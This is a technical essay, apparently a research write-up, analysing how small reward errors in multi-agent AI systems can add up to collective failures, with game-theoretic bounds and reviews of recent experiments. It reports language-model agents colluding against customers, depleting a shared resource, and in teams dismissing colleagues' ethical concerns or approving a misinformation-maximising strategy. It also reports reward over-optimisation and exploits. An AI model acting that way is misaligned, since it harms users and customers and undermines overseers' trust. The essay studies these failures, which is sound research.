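The fleet plays a Markov game, in which all agents act at once and their joint action affects the next state. A joint policy π consists of one policy per agent. Let V_i(π) be agent i's expected return under π, and V_U(π) the expected return in U.

No agent controls the whole joint policy, so we can no longer predict what will happen from knowing which joint policy is best for R_i. Game theorists instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a stated amount ε by such a change.

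In a team game, every agent has the same reward. Potential games are a broader class in which a single function Φ of the joint policy tracks each agent's incentives: whenever one agent changes its policy, its return and Φ change by the same amount. If agents improve their returns one at a time, Φ keeps rising, so they never revisit a joint policy. A team game is a potential game in which Φ is the common return. If two robots play a single round and each receives U plus a private bonus for saving its own battery, they also play a potential game, with Φ equal to U plus both bonuses.

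### What one agent's change can cost

The value-difference bound from the single-agent case also holds for joint policies, so |V_i(π) − V_U(π)| ≤ κ/(1−γ) for every agent and every joint policy. Using this once for an old joint policy π and once for a new one π′ gives

V_U(π′) − V_U(π) ≥ V_i(π′) − V_i(π) − 2κ/(1−γ).

If the change raises agent i's return, the first difference on the right is positive, so U falls by less than 2κ/(1−γ). The change in another agent j's return can differ from the change in U by up to 2κ/(1−γ), so agent j loses less than 4κ/(1−γ). If U is between 0 and 1 at each step, κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the designer loses less than 2 and any other agent less than 4, out of a highest possible return of 100.

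Now let π be the joint policy with the highest return in U. No change can raise V_U, so no change can raise any V_i by more than 2κ/(1−γ). The joint policy that is best for the designer is therefore an approximate equilibrium. This holds even if several agents change their policies together, because the inequality doesn't depend on how many agents change.

The inequality also implies that at an exact equilibrium, no agent can raise U by more than 2κ/(1−γ) on its own. Such a change would raise that agent's own return, which an equilibrium rules out. Several agents acting together might still raise U a great deal.

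### The published constant

Guo and colleagues use a number α to measure how far a Markov game is from being a potential game. For a given function Φ, consider the largest gap, over all agents and policy changes, between the change in an agent's return and the change in Φ. α is the smallest that this largest gap can be made by choosing Φ, so an exact potential game has α = 0. They state in Proposition 4.3 that α is at most 2κ/(1−γ)² in a perturbed Markov team game, which is their name for the set-up above. Using V_U as Φ in the inequality from the last subsection gives α ≤ 2κ/(1−γ).

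The difference comes from the method of proof. Guo and colleagues compare the two changes step by step. Let X be the largest gap. The first step contributes at most 2κ. After it, the old and new policies may lead to different states, for which the proof adds 2γκ/(1−γ), and the remaining gap is at most γX. So

X ≤ 2κ + 2γκ/(1−γ) + γX,

which rearranges to X ≤ 2κ/(1−γ)². But κ/(1−γ) already covers the error over the entire future, and this argument adds it again at every step. The smaller constant requires no new conditions. It uses the same function Φ and an inequality that appears inside the published proof.

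The choice of constant matters a lot at long horizons. With κ = 0.01 and U between 0 and 1:

| γ | Highest possible return | 2κ/(1−γ) | 2κ/(1−γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |

For γ ≥ 0.99, the published bound exceeds any possible return. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. When they estimated α numerically for a three-player game, it grew much more slowly with γ than their formula does.

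The smaller constant is the best possible for two or more agents. Suppose two robots each choose left or right, and U is the same whatever they choose. The first robot's error is +κ if their choices differ and −κ if they match, and the second robot's error has the opposite sign. The first robot therefore gains 2κ by switching when the choices match, and the second gains 2κ by switching when they differ. Four such switches return both robots to their original choices, with total gains of 8κ. Any function Φ of their choices also returns to its starting value, so its four changes sum to zero, and at least one of them must differ from the corresponding gain by at least 2κ. If the robots keep each choice forever, all these amounts are multiplied by 1/(1−γ).

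### Do learning agents reach an equilibrium?

The left-right robots never settle if they take turns improving their own rewards. They lose no utility by this, but it raises the question of whether learning leads anywhere near an equilibrium. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) studies this question for single-round games that the same players repeat.

In general, a tiny change to the payoffs can decide whether play settles. In one of their examples, two players have two strategies each, and play settles at a unique equilibrium. If one payoff changes from, say, 0.001 to −0.001, play cycles through all four strategy combinations forever, and one player gains 2 at one step of the cycle.

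Games close to a potential game have stronger guarantees. Candogan and colleagues define δ as the most that a player's gain from changing strategy can differ between the actual game and the nearby potential game. The game in which everyone receives U is a potential game, and under local alignment δ is at most 2κ. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that if players take turns at random and switch only to strategies that give them a higher reward, then after a finite time play stays among approximate equilibria with ε = δh, where h is the number of joint choices.

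The proof extends the argument about the left-right robots. If play keeps returning to the same joint choices, it follows a loop of at most h steps. The gains in the potential game sum to zero around the loop. Each actual gain differs from the corresponding potential gain by at most δ, so the actual gains sum to at most δh. No actual gain is negative, so none exceeds δh. For the left-right robots, this limit is 8κ, and the actual gains are 2κ.

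h grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two choices each have 1,024 joint choices. With κ = 0.01, δh can be as large as 20.5, so the bound guarantees nothing if U lies between 0 and 1.

Guo and colleagues prove results of this kind for games with many steps. They use Nash regret, which is the most that any player could have gained by switching alone, averaged over training rounds. One of their bounds applies to a version of policy-gradient learning in which all players adjust their policies a little at a time. This bound falls as training continues but levels off at a value proportional to the fourth root of α. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1−γ)^(9/4), which is about 31,600 at γ = 0.99. Using the smaller bound on α divides the fourth root by only 3.2.

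Two algorithms were tested on a game in which 16 players vote on a project. Everyone receives 1 if at least half approve. Each player also receives a private bonus for approving when excitement about the project is high or disapproving when it is low, and a small private penalty for approving. Excitement in the next round depends on how many approve. Both algorithms converged to similar behaviour: almost everyone approved when excitement was high and at least half did when it was low, so the project passed in both states.

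This is encouraging, but it does not test the bound. The experiment's κ = 0.1 sets the scale of the private terms, not their limit. The bonus formula multiplies κ by up to 10, so the first player's bonus is 1, as large as the shared payoff. Even if we subtract the best constant from that player's reward, the error bound is about 0.51. With that value as κ and the experiment's γ of 0.99, the guarantee 2κ/(1−γ) exceeds the highest possible shared return of 100. Guo and colleagues report how the players vote and how quickly they converge, but not how much shared payoff they lose.

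### An equilibrium can be far from the best

The best joint policy is an approximate equilibrium, but other equilibria may be much worse, so even perfect convergence to an equilibrium does not guarantee the designer a good outcome. Suppose two robots have to lift a sofa together. The intended utility U is 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise. Both robots receive a reward equal to U, except that it is 0.01 too high when both wait. Both waiting is then an equilibrium with a utility of 0, because a robot that lifts alone reduces its reward from 0.01 to 0.

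| | Second robot lifts | Second robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| First robot lifts | U = 1, R = 1 | U = 0, R = 0 |
| First robot waits | U = 0, R = 0 | U = 0, R = 0.01 |

If both robots wait, one that starts lifting alone lowers its reward from 0.01 to 0, so waiting is a strict equilibrium. By waiting, the robots lose the entire utility of 1. A single agent that controlled both robots could lose at most 2κ = 0.02, and here it would lose nothing because it would make both lift. If the robots wait forever at γ = 0.99, their discounted loss is 100, compared with a limit of 2 for a single agent.

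The error is only part of the cause. With κ = 0, both waiting is still an equilibrium because neither robot can change U alone, but a robot that occasionally tried lifting would lose nothing. With the error of 0.01, it would lose some reward each time it tried. If the designer valued both waiting at 0.5, both waiting would be a strict equilibrium even without error. Poor equilibria are a general problem in team games, and a small κ does not rule them out.

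How likely the robots are to get stuck depends on where they start. If the second robot lifts with probability q, lifting earns the first robot q and waiting earns it 0.01(1−q). Lifting is better once q exceeds about 1%, so two robots that start by choosing at random will soon learn to lift.

The same reward error can more easily stop a larger team from cooperating. Suppose n robots must all lift, and each one's reward is 0.01 too high whenever it waits, whatever the others do. If the others each lift with probability q, a robot's expected reward for lifting is q^(n−1). At q = 1/2, lifting is better than waiting in teams of up to seven, but with eight robots the expected reward for lifting falls to 0.0078, less than the 0.01 for waiting. In a team of 100, a robot would have to expect each of the others to lift more than 95% of the time for lifting to be better.

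The voting game has a similar trap. If excitement is low and all 16 players disapprove, the project fails and excitement stays low. A player who switched to approving would lose a bonus and incur a penalty without changing the result or the level of excitement, so nobody switches and the shared payoff stays at 0 forever. Guo and colleagues started every player with an even chance of approving in each state, which probably helped the group avoid this outcome.

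Randomness in the agents' choices can help them escape. Under logit response, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and chooses by the same exponential rule as under entropy regularisation, with temperature τ. Candogan and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks to zero, the agents end up spending almost all their time at joint choices whose potential is within 4δ(h−1) of the maximum. When U is the potential, this guarantee applies to the intended utility itself. In the sofa game, δ is 0.01 and h is 4, so the bound is 0.12, and lifting together is the only joint choice within it.

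Agents with little noise can take a long time to reach that outcome. At τ = 0.001, when both robots are waiting and one reconsiders, it tries lifting only about once in 22,000 times. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of agents grows. For ten agents with two choices each and δ = 0.02, it allows a loss of 82.

Another learning rule, fictitious play, gives less protection. Each player responds to how often the others have used each action so far. Candogan and colleagues show that the players' long-run frequencies reach a potential at least as high as that of the worst approximate equilibrium. In the sofa game, one of those equilibria is for both players to wait, which has a utility of 0, so the result guarantees nothing there.

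Collina and colleagues describe an arrangement in which several AI systems each commit to a way of advising a user, and she works with whichever one offers her the highest expected utility. Their Theorem 6 states that, in every equilibrium, she gets within 2ε of the utility a perfectly aligned system would give her, where ε is the error in their market condition. Under local alignment, ε is at most κ. To prove the bound in this case, suppose she fell short by more than 2κ in some equilibrium. Any one system could switch to the advice a perfectly aligned system would give, and she would choose it. Her utility would rise by more than 2κ, so that system's own reward would rise too. The system would therefore have a reason to switch, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

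This proof works because one system can bring about the good outcome alone, which neither robot can do in the sofa game. If each robot could propose a plan for both, and the company chose the proposal with the highest U, waiting could not be an equilibrium. But the company would have to judge the proposals by U, which designers usually can't do when they rely on a reward.

### Small losses that add up across agents

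A fleet can also do badly when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose 100 robots each choose between the road and a shortcut across a park. U is 2 if they all use the road, and each robot that crosses the park lowers U by 0.019. Each robot's error is −0.01 on the road and +0.01 in the park, so κ = 0.01.

Whatever the other robots do, a robot that takes the shortcut lowers U by 0.019 but raises its own error by 0.02, so its reward rises by 0.001. All 100 robots therefore cross the park, and U falls by 1.9, from 2 to 0.1. Each change is within the limit of 2κ = 0.02 on the harm from one agent's change, but together the 100 changes destroy 95% of the utility. Each robot's own reward also falls, from 1.99 to 0.11.

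Using the road is an approximate equilibrium, since no robot can gain more than 0.001 by leaving it. But a robot that maximises its reward will leave for any gain, however small. The game is also an exact potential game, because each robot's error depends only on its own choice, so the learning results apply with δ = 0. The potential Φ is U plus the sum of the errors, and it rises from 1 to 1.1 as U collapses. The learning results guarantee that the robots reach the only exact equilibrium, which is the bad one.

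We can bound the total loss if U is a sum of N parts, each depending only on one agent's own states and actions, and no agent's actions influence another's states. At an equilibrium, no agent could improve its part by more than 2κ/(1−γ), so the total loss is at most 2Nκ/(1−γ). This bound doesn't apply to the sofa game because U there depends on the combination of choices. For a single round and a stake of 1, the bound rules out failure only if κ is below 0.005 with 100 agents and below 0.0005 with 1,000.

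How much the bound protects against harm depends on the size of κ relative to one agent's influence on U. A robot's reward can favor a harmful action whenever the action lowers U by less than 2κ. In the park, each robot controls one hundredth of the possible damage, so an error bound of about 0.5% of that damage is enough for its reward to favor doing harm. If 1,000 robots could do the same total damage, 0.05% would be enough. Adding agents makes each one less influential, so a designer who keeps κ fixed as the fleet grows gets less and less protection from it.

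### Independent and shared errors

One might hope that with many agents the errors would cancel. Collina and colleagues give conditions under which they do. Their model treats the training of each AI system as a random draw. Each system's utility lies between 0 and 1, equals the user's utility on average for every action and condition of the world, and is independent of the others. The plain average of k such utilities is then within ε of the user's everywhere, with probability at least 1 − p, if

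k > ln(2m/p)/(2ε²),

where m is the number of combinations of action and condition.

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each combination, then adds up the chances of failure. The inequality limits the chance that an average of independent bounded numbers is far from its mean. With 10,000 combinations, ε = 0.1 and p = 1%, the guarantee requires 726 systems. With a million combinations it requires only 956, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations.

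Averaging does not reduce an error that all the systems share. If every system overrates a drug by 0.2, the average of a thousand systems also overrates it by 0.2. Averaging also helps much less when errors are partly shared. When the errors of any two systems have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 systems reduces the typical error by only 29%, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

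Copies of one model are likely to share errors, and an experiment by Collina and colleagues points that way. They asked a language model to rate films under 100 different wordings of one prompt and compared the results with average human ratings. The plain average of the 100 versions did worse than the best single version. If the versions' errors had been independent, with mean zero and similar sizes, the average's mean squared error would have been about a hundredth of a typical version's. A weighted average had an error 71% below the best version's on films left out of the fitting, but fitting the weights required human ratings of other films. Separately trained models might have errors that overlap less, since rewording a prompt is a mild kind of variation.

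Independence helps less when nobody averages the rewards and each agent simply acts on its own. Suppose each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of an error that sends it across the park. On average one robot crosses, whether the errors are independent or all the robots share a single one. The distribution is very different, though:

| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots crossing | 1 | 1 |
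| Chance that at least one crosses | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that more than half cross | practically zero | 1% |

If damage grows in proportion to the number of crossings, the expected loss is the same in both columns. A robot with an error in the other direction stays on the road, which doesn't repair the grass. If the park can recover from a few crossings but not from fifty, independent errors are much safer. A shared error is safer if a single crossing would do all the damage, for instance by setting off an alarm that shuts down the whole fleet.

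Copies of one model can share an error in two ways. Each copy may overrate its own shortcut, so their rewards have the same form but favor different actions, and all 100 robots cross. Alternatively, the company may score the fleet's joint action once and send every robot the same number. The robots then play a team game with a common reward R that is within κ of U. Every change that benefits a robot raises R, so U falls by no more than 2κ/(1−γ) however many changes they make. In a single round in the park, that limit is 0.02, which allows one robot to cross but not two. A common reward does not solve the sofa problem, where both robots already receive the same reward and can still get stuck waiting.

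## Can agents that each serve their own task still fail together?

The robots in the fleet all shared one intended utility. In the separate-task reading, each agent i has its own task utility U_i. The agents can then do badly together even with no reward error, because the assumption doesn't limit how much one agent's work harms another's.

### Zero error, bad result

Suppose ten agents share a computer. Each can run its job at high priority, which adds 1 to its own task utility but slows the other jobs and lowers every other agent's utility by 0.2. If nobody does this, they all score 0. Whatever the others do, an agent scores 1 more by choosing high priority, so all ten choose it and each ends up with 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8. The gains and losses would cancel with six agents, and everyone is worse off with seven or more.

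Suppose also that the designer's overall goal is the sum of the ten task utilities. Then the constant α from the first section, which measures how far the combined task rewards are from the overall reward, is zero too. The total still falls from 0 to −8, because each agent maximises only its own part of the total, and the loss of 1.8 that it causes the others appears only in their parts.

The error is large if we instead compare each reward with the total, as in the shared-utility reading. An agent's reward equals the total when nobody uses high priority, but when everybody does, the reward is −0.8 and the total is −8, a difference of 7.2. Even if we shift the reward by the best constant, κ is 3.6.

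The designer could score each agent on the difference its choice makes to the total. High priority would then earn 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and an error could make it attractive only if κ were above 0.4. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier training methods of this kind. These methods require the designer to know, or be able to simulate, how each agent affects the rest.

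Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that even perfect local alignment cannot prevent failure when feedback and collective incentives dominate. Their paper is a taxonomy and has no experiments. The shared computer example shows that such a failure is possible, but whether it happens depends on the costs. If high priority cost every other agent 0.1 instead of 0.2, each of the ten agents would end up 0.1 better off.

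### Splitting a global goal into local ones

Altmann and colleagues argue that building a multi-agent system usually involves two approximations. The designer splits a global specification into one local specification per agent, then derives a policy from each, which introduces training error. The split can go wrong even if every policy meets its local specification perfectly. Altmann and colleagues use "emergence" for cases where a system satisfies all its local specifications but not the global one.

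They demonstrate this in small grid worlds, where each step subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching a target adds 50. In one world, two agents start in adjoining rooms and must pass through the same doorway to reach their targets. Each takes the shortest path. They arrive at the doorway at the same moment, and neither can get through. The run ends after 30 steps without either agent reaching its target. When the designers send one learning agent on a two-step detour first, both agents reach their targets in 13 steps on average.

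In the other world, two agents collect five coins. Both head for the same coin, one gets there first, and the other trails behind it collecting nothing. The same thing happened in 15 of 20 random layouts. Changing the step penalties or the way agents choose their targets saved at least four steps on average.

In the doorway example, unlike the shared computer one, the blocked agents also fail at their own tasks. By taking the detour, an agent could have scored about 50 − 13 = 37 instead of −30. It didn't because the designers had prepared each agent alone, without information about the other. Training the two together might solve the problem, but it would not help the agents on the shared computer, which already make the best choice for their own tasks.

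### When the same agents meet repeatedly

Agents that meet many times can punish each other, which may make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the ten agents share the computer for 100 rounds, know this in advance, and add up their scores without discounting. Each agent uses low priority until one of them uses high priority, then uses high priority for the rest of the game.

An agent that breaks the agreement in round 100 gains 1. If it does so in round 99, it gains 1 but loses 0.8 in the last round. Any earlier, and it loses more than it gains. The most it can gain is therefore 1 over the whole game, or 0.01 per round. If every agent ignores average gains of 0.01 or less, the agreement is an approximate equilibrium and can last all 100 rounds. (This requires the agents to average over the whole game. With ten rounds left, the same gain is 0.1 per remaining round.)

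Agents that maximise their scores exactly will not keep the agreement. No punishment can follow round 100, so everyone uses high priority in that round. Behaviour in round 99 can't change that, so everyone uses high priority then too, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. Each agent ends up with −80 instead of 0.

A small reward error that depends only on the current round's choices does not restore cooperation. Such an error can shift the comparison between high and low priority by at most 2κ, so high priority remains better whenever κ is below 0.5. With κ = 0.005, the shift is at most 0.01 per round, equal to the gain that the tolerant agents ignore. But an exact maximiser still chooses high priority in every round, because it gains at least 0.99 each time by doing so.

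Errors that depend on past play can accumulate. Suppose every reward is normally 0.01 too high, but if anyone uses high priority in the first 50 rounds, every reward is 0.01 too low from that round on. An agent that breaks the agreement in round 50 gains 1 but loses 0.02 in each of 51 rounds, or 1.02 in total. Even exact maximisers can therefore cooperate for 50 rounds, although κ is only 0.01.

Agents' willingness to pass up small gains can also support cooperation that the designer does not want. If the agents are sellers, low priority could represent keeping prices high, and high priority could represent undercutting the others. The same calculation then shows that the sellers can sustain collusion against customers. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies in which language-model agents colluded or divided up markets without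 being explicitly told to.

If there is no known last round, exact maximisers can cooperate as long as they give the future enough weight. An agent that breaks the agreement gains 1 now and loses 0.8 in every later round, a discounted loss of 0.8γ/(1−γ), so the agreement can hold if γ is at least 0.56. At γ = 0.99 the loss is 79.2, and errors that depend only on the current round could make breaking the agreement worthwhile only if κ exceeded 0.39. However, everyone using high priority forever is also an equilibrium, so the agents may never reach the better one, as with the robots and the sofa.

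### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested language models in a similar repeated game. Four copies of one model each managed a household's electricity and drew on a shared reserve. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started at 30 kWh, the level at which it refilled fastest. After using its own daytime surplus, each household still needed 2.75 kWh per round, or 11 kWh in total for the four.

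The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted. They warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but did not ask the agents to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate and did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds. The researchers varied how fast the reserve regrew and ran each model ten times in each condition.

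They measured a reserve gap, the average fraction by which the reserve fell short of the level at which it grows fastest. They also calculated what households would do if each maximised only its own discounted service.

| | Demand equals peak regrowth | Demand 10% above | Demand 20% above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
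| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested calculation, γ = 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Self-interested calculation, γ = 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When demand was 20% above peak regrowth, the reserve was almost empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The households could have avoided this by cutting flexible demand or contributing more of their surplus. They made more than 93% of their forced grid purchases, measured by energy, in the second half of the run, so the agents mostly harmed their own later supply.

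The last row of the table suggests that separate tasks alone did not cause the depletion. Households that cared only about themselves would have kept the reserve healthy with a discount factor γ of 0.95, but the models behaved more like households with γ near 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim that the models have such a discount factor, and they list poor planning, misunderstanding of how the reserve regrows and failure to coordinate as possible causes. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that poor planning was at least part of its problem, but the extra effort did not help the other two models.

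The calculation is approximate because it considers only households that always contribute, save and request the same fractions, and it assumes an endless game. The study also had no condition in which one copy of a model controlled all four households, which would have helped to separate bad planning from conflict between tasks.

### Teams of language-model agents

The shared-energy agents had separate goals from the start. Agents in a team share a goal, but a manager usually splits the work into separate tasks. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics.

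Ten tasks were to write a consulting proposal and were based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One was to propose how a regional bank could raise its profits; in the real case, a lender had done this through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times. A language model graded the proposals for business value and for adherence to the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

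With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. Single agents refused more consulting requests, and refusals received perfect ethics scores. Excluding refusals narrowed the ethics gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters, who judged 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them, gave the teams an average of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72.

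Transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. Some agents raised concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

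The gap varied by model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap with Opus 4.5 fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, but GPT-4.1's single agents already had low ethics scores, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails correctly.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, followed up with newer Claude models. For the software tasks, a manager split the work among eight coders, who could not message each other. The sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which put the average cost of catching that many at $1,445 or more, so the agents had to choose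 which goal to sacrifice.

The table shows how many percentage points the teams' safety scores fell below those of the single agents. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
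| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability or from its gap on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. The 84% is not a causal estimate, because nobody assigned the behaviours at random. The language model that labelled them also had access to each run's final result, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours account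 for only 16% of the gap, which is not statistically significant.

Code reviews and a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document written by the manager with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. This brought the teams up to the single agents' level on the sepsis task and closed about two thirds of the average gap on the news task. In effect, the lead's own task became the global goal, which the manager had not assigned to anyone when splitting the work.

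### Were the agents aligned to begin with?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites several studies, including one by Shen and colleagues, as evidence that aligned agents can form misaligned groups. He concedes that none of these studies establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. He also argues that a harmful outcome does not by itself prove misalignment, and that researchers should set the target in advance instead of inferring it from what went wrong.

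The concession matters because none of the experiments on language models measured κ. Shen and colleagues show that a model behaves better when it handles a whole task alone, but a model working alone receives different inputs from one working in a team. An agent that writes a good proposal by itself may still respond badly to an email from a colleague who dismisses an ethical concern. The individual agent would then be making an error in a state that the single-agent test never reached, and a uniform bound would have to cover that error.

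One result from Srinivasan and colleagues points towards individual error. In some teams, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it found. This made safety part of each coder's task but did not close the sepsis gap. If missing instructions were the only problem, adding them should have helped more.

To test whether agents that each serve their own task can still fail together, an experimenter would first define each agent's task utility U_i and the overall utility. They would then put each agent alone into situations that arise in the team, for example by replaying recorded messages from the others. Because a language model's reward can't be observed directly, they would measure how much more U_i the agent could have obtained by changing only its own behaviour. If the agents' policies form an equilibrium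 under their rewards, local alignment limits this loss to 2κ/(1−γ). Finally, they would run the whole team and compare its overall utility with the best that any joint policy could achieve.

On the shared computer, each agent's own-task loss is 0 and the joint loss is 8, so the harm comes entirely from effects between tasks. In the doorway, a blocked agent loses about 67 points on its own task, so the joint failure is weak evidence of what competent agents would do. The energy study comes closest to testing whether competent agents fail together, because it compares the models with self-interested households. At γ = 0.95 the comparison suggests a substantial own-task loss, but at γ = 0.90 it suggests very little for Grok. To choose between these estimates, the researchers would have had to specify in advance how much each agent should care about later rounds.

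## Do trained AI systems behave as the decomposition predicts?

The regret bounds apply to an agent that maximises R, or comes within a known amount δ of the maximum. Developers train a model by letting it act, scoring the results with R, and adjusting its policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't build R into the model as its goal. The trained policy may fall short of the best one for R, and in situations that training didn't cover, it may do things that R would score badly.

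### Two routes from a small error to bad behaviour

A small error can change which policy earns the most reward. Training then pushes the model towards the wrong policy, as with the agent that idles forever. Training can also reward an exploit and so teach the model a disposition that it carries into other situations, including ones where the exploit earns nothing.

Suppose the delivery robot trains only in dry weather. Handing over a parcel has utility 1 and leaving it on the step has utility 0.99, but the reward for the step is 0.02 too high, so the robot learns to leave parcels there and loses 0.01 of utility per delivery. In the rain, leaving a parcel on the step has utility 0. If the reward is also within 0.02 of the utility in the rain, an agent that maximised R would hand parcels over whenever it rained. But the trained robot has not trained in rain and may still leave parcels on the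 step, losing 1 per delivery even though κ is only 0.02.

The regret bound still holds here, but it doesn't guarantee low regret. For one delivery the bound is 2κ + δ, where δ is the reward the robot gives up by not maximising R. In the rain δ is at least 0.96, and κ does not limit it. Training in the rain would teach the robot to hand parcels over in wet weather, while more training in dry weather would only strengthen its existing habit.

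When R favours the wrong policy, the theory covers partly trained models as well as perfect maximisers. Suppose training raises the average reward per answer by a and lowers the average utility by b. The average reward is within κ of the average utility both before and after training, so κ must be at least (a + b)/2. An experiment can therefore show that κ is large without examining individual errors, but it can't show that κ is small, because the model's answers may not include those with the worst errors.

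### When more optimisation lowers utility

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capability affects how it behaves under a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks.

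With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these cases it fell suddenly. One traffic simulation rewarded average speed, as in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. Small networks let cars merge onto a motorway, while larger ones learned to block them.

The type of flaw seemed to matter. Four of the nine rewards included the right considerations with the wrong weights, and one of these led to a fall. Four others used different quantities to stand in for the goal, and three of these led to a fall. The ninth covered only part of the road and also led to a fall. This fits the earlier contrast between giving care a slightly wrong weight and leaving it out, although nine rewards are too few to establish a pattern.

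In most cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated, both early in training and at its end, but this did not prevent the fall. The fall was also hard to detect. Pan and colleagues tried to spot bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each of their three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

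These results also show that the regret bound can't predict which of two agents will lose less, because it is only an upper limit on the loss. A weaker agent falls further short of the maximum reward, so its δ is larger and its bound is looser, yet the weaker agents in the traffic simulation served the designer better.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, so its score served as U. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. As optimisation increased, the large model's score for the language model's answers first rose and then fell.

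If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the following formulas fit the gain in utility well:

d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling;

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so utility fell more slowly.

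Random noise in the reward would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the error is independent of utility and either normal or confined to a narrow range, expected utility keeps rising with the reward, up to a small correction. They think utility fell mainly because optimisation led to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better may overrate answers that are far too long.

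The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which utility can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. It also describes a search over prompts that, without training the model, raised a score for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary. The model did not identify defects any more precisely.

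### Over-optimisation in recent models

Many developers now reward answers that a program can't grade by having a second language model check them against a rubric, a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, they graded answers to a separate set of questions with both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

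On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 percentage points by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising.

If the two judges' scores stand for R and U, the fall on the scientific questions implies that κ is at least 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward within 0.05 of the stronger judge's score on every answer could not have produced that fall. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, so this bound does not measure error relative to the designer's intentions.

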